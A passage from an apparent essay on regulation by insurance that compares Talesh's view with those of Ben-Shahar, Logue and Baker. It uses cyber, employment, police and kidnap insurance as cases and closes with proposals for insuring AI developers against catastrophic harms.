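During the pandemic, some customers opened the same route so that staff could work from home. At-Bay warned them, and about half closed it within a day. The expert had an obvious interest in these figures, and refusing risky applicants would reduce At-Bay's claims even if it made nobody safer. But the customers who responded to the warnings did become safer. The same expert had criticised other insurers' use of security scores, yet At-Bay also scanned from the outside, which suggests that the bigger problem was how little other insurers did with the results.

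In late 2021, as ransomware losses rose, insurers raised prices, restricted cover and said they were demanding better security. Talesh acknowledges this in his notes, but calls it "an unanswered empirical question" whether they really were.

There is now some evidence that they were, at least in healthcare. FIR Risk Advisory's *When Insurance Becomes a Security Tool* summarises an August 2025 white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, in which 80% of respondents said they had added security controls, staff or audits to qualify for insurance or reduce their premiums. That is very different from what Talesh's interviewees described. But healthcare organisations may not be typical, and the figure doesn't show whether the changes prevented any attacks.

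The evidence on losses is harder to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, cites a survey of German businesses in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the whole economy rose by 250%. Insurance may have helped, but the companies that bought it may already have been more careful, and insurers may have turned away those most likely to be attacked.

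*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also points out that some American cyber insurers pay out a much larger share of their premiums in claims than others. It argues that accurate pricing alone can't explain the gap, and that choosing customers carefully, requiring security measures and giving advice must also play a part. But an insurer can reduce its claims just by choosing safer customers, which doesn't make the companies it rejects any safer. The paper adds that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers reduce harm, partly because insurance can encourage crime.

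Even the industry's own researchers are cautious. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance think tank, says the evidence suggests that cyber insurers pay claims and influence their customers' security. But its figure, that 92% of the potentially covered losses customers reported fell within their cover, concerns only the payment of claims. In its full report, the association calls cyber insurance a potentially powerful but "still under-realised" way of improving security.

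Competition may also be weakening the new requirements. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper about insuring advanced AI, cites a 2025 report in which the insurance broker Aon described the cyber market as still favourable to buyers. If Talesh is right about soft markets, insurers will find it harder to insist on good security when customers can easily go elsewhere.

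## How Talesh's view compares with those of Ben-Shahar, Logue and Baker

Talesh thinks that insurers can sometimes succeed as regulators, and Ben-Shahar and Logue never claimed that they always do. They disagree about whether insurers reduce harm when they reduce their payouts, whether competition rewards prevention or lax terms, and whether insurers pass on the law's incentives or change what the law means. Tom Baker, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, holds a view between theirs but closer to Talesh's.

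### Baker's position

Baker has influenced both sides. He and Thomas Farrish studied how liability insurance might regulate firearms before Ben-Shahar and Logue wrote their article. In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff (2013) credit Ben-Shahar and Logue with improving the approach Baker and Farrish had used, and build on the improved version. Talesh thanks Baker for guidance going back to law school, and extends Baker's work with Jonathan Simon on how institutions govern people by managing risks. On the back cover of Talesh's book, Baker calls it "an outstanding work", though he may not accept every conclusion.

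Baker and Swedloff list seven activities through which liability insurers can regulate their customers:

- Risk-based pricing: insurers charge riskier customers more, which rewards care and tells customers which precautions matter.
- Underwriting: insurers can give applicants safety advice while assessing them, even if they can't work out what discount the advice is worth.
- Contract design: insurers leave part of the loss with the customer, for example through a deductible or a percentage share of every claim.
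- Claims management: insurers often control the defence and settlement of lawsuits, and learn from them what goes wrong.
- Loss prevention services: insurers supply what Talesh calls risk management services.
- Research and education: insurers pay for safety research that also helps people they don't insure.
- Engagement with public regulators: insurers may press the government to require a precaution, such as seat belts or airbags in cars.

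Baker and Swedloff also say that one reason to trust insurers' advice is that insurers "bond" it. A company that suffers a loss after taking a consultant's bad advice has to prove that the consultant was negligent and caused the loss in order to recover it from the consultant. But an insurer has to pay for a covered loss whether its advice was good or bad.

Ben-Shahar and Logue would agree with all of this. But Baker and Swedloff found wide variation between kinds of insurance. Car insurers do a lot of safety research and work with public regulators, while directors' and officers' insurers do little of either. The bond also covers only losses the insurer has to pay for, and a liability insurer doesn't pay for every harm its customers cause.

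### Does cutting payouts cut harm?

In an invented example, the employers covered by one insurer commit 100 wrongs against their workers each year. Ten of these wrongs lead to successful claims of $100,000 each. The insurer can pay for training that prevents 20 of the wrongs, or for legal help that defeats half of the claims. The wrongs that training prevents would have been as likely as the others to lead to a claim.

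| What the insurer does | Wrongs | Successful claims | Insurer's payouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 10 | $1,000,000 |
| Prevents 20 wrongs | 80 | 8 | $800,000 |
| Defeats half of the claims | 100 | 5 | $500,000 |

Prevention saves the insurer $200,000, while legal help saves it $500,000 but prevents no wrongs and leaves five more workers without compensation. If the two cost the same, the insurer makes more money from legal help. The insurer could pay for both, but once half of the claims fail, preventing 20 wrongs saves only another $100,000.

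This is Talesh's worry about the advice employment insurers gave on who counts as a supervisor. Most of Ben-Shahar and Logue's examples are different because liability for the harm is harder to dispute. A driver who hits the car in front, for example, rarely has much of a defence. If legal help defeated only one claim in twenty, it would save the insurer $50,000 on average, and prevention would be the better investment.

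Policing offers some support for Ben-Shahar and Logue. American towns buy insurance against lawsuits over police misconduct. The law professor John Rappaport, who studied these insurers, reports in *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) that some pressed police departments to correct or dismiss officers who seemed likely to cost the insurers money. Departments dismissed people of every rank up to chief, and some towns closed their police forces after losing their insurance.

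Rappaport thinks insurers may do better than traditional regulators at reducing excessive force, which often causes obvious and expensive injuries that quickly lead to claims. Dismissing a violent officer is more likely to prevent harm than changing a supervisor's job title. His examples show that insurers can change what police departments do, but they don't show how much misconduct insurers prevent overall. According to the LPE Project, a website on law and political economy, insurers have less direct influence over large cities, which tend to insure themselves and only sometimes buy commercial cover for very large judgments.

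Baker's work with the political economist Anja Shortland is closer to Talesh's view. They conducted 25 interviews with people who knew about insurance for kidnapping, ransomware and other cyber risks. In Talesh's summary, they found that European kidnap insurers focused on containing extortion, while American liability insurers focused on reducing liability rather than crime. A kidnap insurer saves money when kidnappers take fewer people and settle for less, but an insurer worried mainly about lawsuits after a data breach can save money by managing the lawsuits, even if the attackers go on to rob someone else.

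The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz raise the more basic objection that most of what insurers do about moral hazard only limits the damage that insurance itself causes. In the earlier safeguard example, the discount prevented losses only by comparison with a flat premium, because the firm would have installed the safeguard if it had been uninsured. Ben-Shahar and Logue's figure for leaking fuel tanks has the same weakness, because private insurance replaced government funds that already paid for the leaks. The figure doesn't show whether insured owners were more careful than uninsured ones would have been.

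Abraham and Schwarcz therefore side with Talesh, but their objection would apply even to an insurer whose advice was excellent. Cristian Trout replies in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that uninsured companies often take too little care, because they couldn't pay for all the harm they might do, expect the government to rescue them, or are overconfident. Insurance can make these companies safer, as long as the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Insurers may also know more than their customers about prevention, as Ben-Shahar and Logue argue. Trout says nobody disputes that insurance sometimes reduces harm in this way. The dispute is over how often it does and under what conditions.

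### Does competition reward prevention or lax terms?

Ben-Shahar and Logue expect insurers that prevent losses to offer lower premiums and win customers. Talesh found that cyber insurers won customers by asking them fewer questions. But he also describes competition working much as Ben-Shahar and Logue would hope at At-Bay, an insurer that scanned its customers' networks every month and offered better terms to companies that improved their security. An expert there told him that companies often got a quote, fixed the problems it identified and came back for a better one before buying. At-Bay operated in the same soft market that led other insurers to ask for so little, but it could reward security improvements because it could see whether a company had made them.

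Kidnap insurance suggests that cooperation sometimes works better than competition. According to *Insurance as Crime Governance*, a report from the British security think tank RUSI, kidnap insurance has existed since the 1930s and once had problems like those ransomware now causes. Insurers responded by building a system that discourages kidnapping and keeps it stable. An insurer that pays one gang too much makes kidnapping more attractive, which also costs its rivals money. All insurers gain from restraint, but each may be tempted to pay more to free its own customer quickly. Cyber insurers have a similar problem with ransoms, and fierce competition makes it harder to solve.

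Talesh's history of American property insurance shows that cooperation among insurers has its own dangers. Early in the twentieth century, insurers set prices together through associations, which also inspected buildings and promised lower rates for safer ones. Less competition made it easier for insurers to insist on safety, but also easier to overcharge customers, which the associations did. In response, 33 states passed laws between 1911 and 1928 that regulated joint pricing but left it in place.

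Baker's later work is more hopeful than Talesh's. In *How Crime Shapes Insurance and Insurance Shapes Crime*, Baker and Shortland (2023) looked at car theft, art theft, kidnapping, ransomware and payment card fraud. They found that insurers worked with customers, governments and others to reduce losses, particularly when criminals' new methods destabilised the market. If this pattern holds generally, insurers that ask little of their customers in a soft market may ask much more after heavy losses. Talesh did most of his fieldwork in a soft market, so he may have observed cyber insurers when they were most lax.

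### Do insurers pass on the law's signal or change its meaning?

In Ben-Shahar and Logue's account, legislators and courts decide who must pay for harm, and insurers turn those decisions into prices and practical instructions. Talesh thinks such economic accounts leave out insurers' role in making the law, and his six-stage theory describes that role.

He also applies the theory to the rules that govern insurers themselves. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners is a private body made up of state insurance regulators, and much of its money comes from fees paid by insurers. After many insurers failed in the 1980s, it began accrediting state insurance departments and came under pressure to include standards on how insurers treat customers. Insurers withheld their fees, and the association dropped those standards, agreed to regular meetings with the industry and hired a former insurance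 lobbyist as a senior executive.

This is good evidence that insurers can weaken regulation, but ordinary lobbying explains most of it. The evidence doesn't show that insurers change what a law means to the companies they advise. The employment and cyber cases test that claim more directly.

Ben-Shahar and Logue don't deny that insurers help write the rules, since lawmakers adopted many of the insurers' fire codes. It is harder to know whether these rules serve the law's purpose. A bad fire code is likely to be noticed because fires are easy to count. It is much harder to tell whether a staff handbook reduces discrimination, and a judge may accept one simply because most employers have one. Talesh's theory is therefore more convincing for laws whose success is hard to measure.

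Baker had long seen insurance as a form of power. He suggested in a 1996 article, which he and Swedloff quote, that its most important effect might be "not increased loss, but rather increased social control" by insurers. He and Swedloff still organise the seven insurer activities they describe around moral hazard, as an economist would, but they call that framework thin and say that insurers have other motives. Talesh goes further, arguing that insurers also change what public bodies think the law requires.

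### What each side would change

Talesh wants cyber insurers to give discounts for good security, require some improvements before selling a policy and monitor customers throughout the year. Ben-Shahar and Logue recommend much the same tools. Unlike them, Talesh doubts that the market will make insurers use these tools, so he also wants the government to do more.

Talesh proposes a federal privacy law with clear minimum standards, which would leave insurers less room to decide what "reasonable" security means. Insurers would have to share anonymised data on losses, and states would consider requiring brokers to qualify before selling cyber insurance. He also wants cybersecurity training to start in elementary school. Software makers would be liable for damage caused by known flaws they had failed to fix, and couldn't use contracts to escape that liability. People in the insurance industry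 told him they supported this liability, but they have an interest in it, because insurers might recover some losses from software makers.

His most ambitious proposal is a federal financial backstop, meaning that the government would help pay insurers' losses after a catastrophic cyberattack. He drafted a bill for it with Bryan Cunningham, an expert in cybersecurity and privacy law. The backstop would apply to attacks that caused, or seemed likely to cause, more than $10 billion in insured losses, a threshold he admits is arbitrary. Insurers could choose whether to join, but those that did would have to meet four conditions:

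1. Their cyber customers maintain a minimum level of security set by federal officials.
2. Those customers report attacks promptly and share information about them.
3. The insurers accept the government's finding on who carried out an attack.
4. The insurers stop using "act of war" exclusions to avoid paying for attacks by foreign states.

The first condition would help with the problem of competition, because insurers in the scheme could not win customers by dropping the minimum standards, though insurers outside it still could. The backstop would create moral hazard among insurers, who would have less reason to worry about catastrophes if the government shared the cost. The minimum standards could also become another checklist that companies complete without becoming safer, which is Talesh's complaint about existing practice. The British government rejected a similar idea because it might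 harm competition, a decision he considers short-sighted.

Baker and Shortland also see a large role for government. *The Government Behind Insurance Governance* (2022) describes six cases in which insurance markets relied on public support. Governments regulated the risky activity, invested in making it safer or shared the cost of losses. Talesh's plan includes all three. Logue's proposal is much narrower. He would protect insurers from lawsuits over their inspections, on the assumption that many would inspect more if the law stopped discouraging them. Rappaport suggests that states could regulate the police through their insurers. Abraham and Schwarcz doubt that requiring people to buy insurance can make up for weak regulation.

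### Insuring AI developers

The same disagreements now arise over artificial intelligence. Talesh's book discusses AI as a tool that insurers use, and takes no position on insuring the companies that develop it. Trout (2026) says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some insurers are starting to exclude AI risks from their policies, while specialist insurers and start-ups are starting to cover them. Trout now works for one such start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though he did the research before joining it.

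*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance could do the most good where a catastrophic accident would harm people other than a developer's customers. Customers can punish a developer for a bad product by leaving, but bystanders can't. Such an accident might also cost more than the developer could pay. An insurer would have a reason to prevent it, though only up to the policy's limit.

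Trout thinks insurance would work best if victims didn't have to prove that the developer was at fault. In the example of the 100 wrongs, this rule would make claims harder to defeat, so the insurer would gain more from prevention. But Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that making businesses pay regardless of fault could raise the cost of insurance and hurt the people the rule is meant to protect.

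Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects to proposals that would let developers choose their own private safety auditors. He would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever assessed the risk had money at stake. This is close to Baker and Swedloff's point about bonded advice. But cyber insurers also had money at stake, and most still asked very little of their customers.

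Trout's plan deals with that problem by limiting competition. The government would require developers to insure against catastrophic risks, in a way that encouraged them to use a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. A developer couldn't then threaten to move to a more lenient insurer. It would also have a reason to care about other developers' safety, since it would share the cost of their accidents. But the developers would own the body that was supposed to restrain them, and might agree to be lenient with one another. Trout would ban "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they insure, but a mutual with only a few members could have a milder form of the same problem.

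Another question is who would decide what safe AI development means. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are sceptical of relying on insurers. Schwarcz is Abraham's co-author, and Josephine Wolff has written a history of cyber insurance. They point out that a 2025 California law requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards but limits penalties to $1 million. Penalties that small would give an insurer little reason to check whether the safeguards worked. Yet if the law said little about which safeguards were adequate, courts and regulators might rely on whatever insurers asked for.

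*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that governments license independent organisations to check developers against agreed standards. Insurers could use the results to set prices. The paper also proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States. Like Talesh's plan for cyberattacks, the backstop would protect insurers from losses too large for them to bear. Whether it also made AI safer would depend on what developers had to do to qualify for the cover, and on whether anyone checked that those requirements worked.
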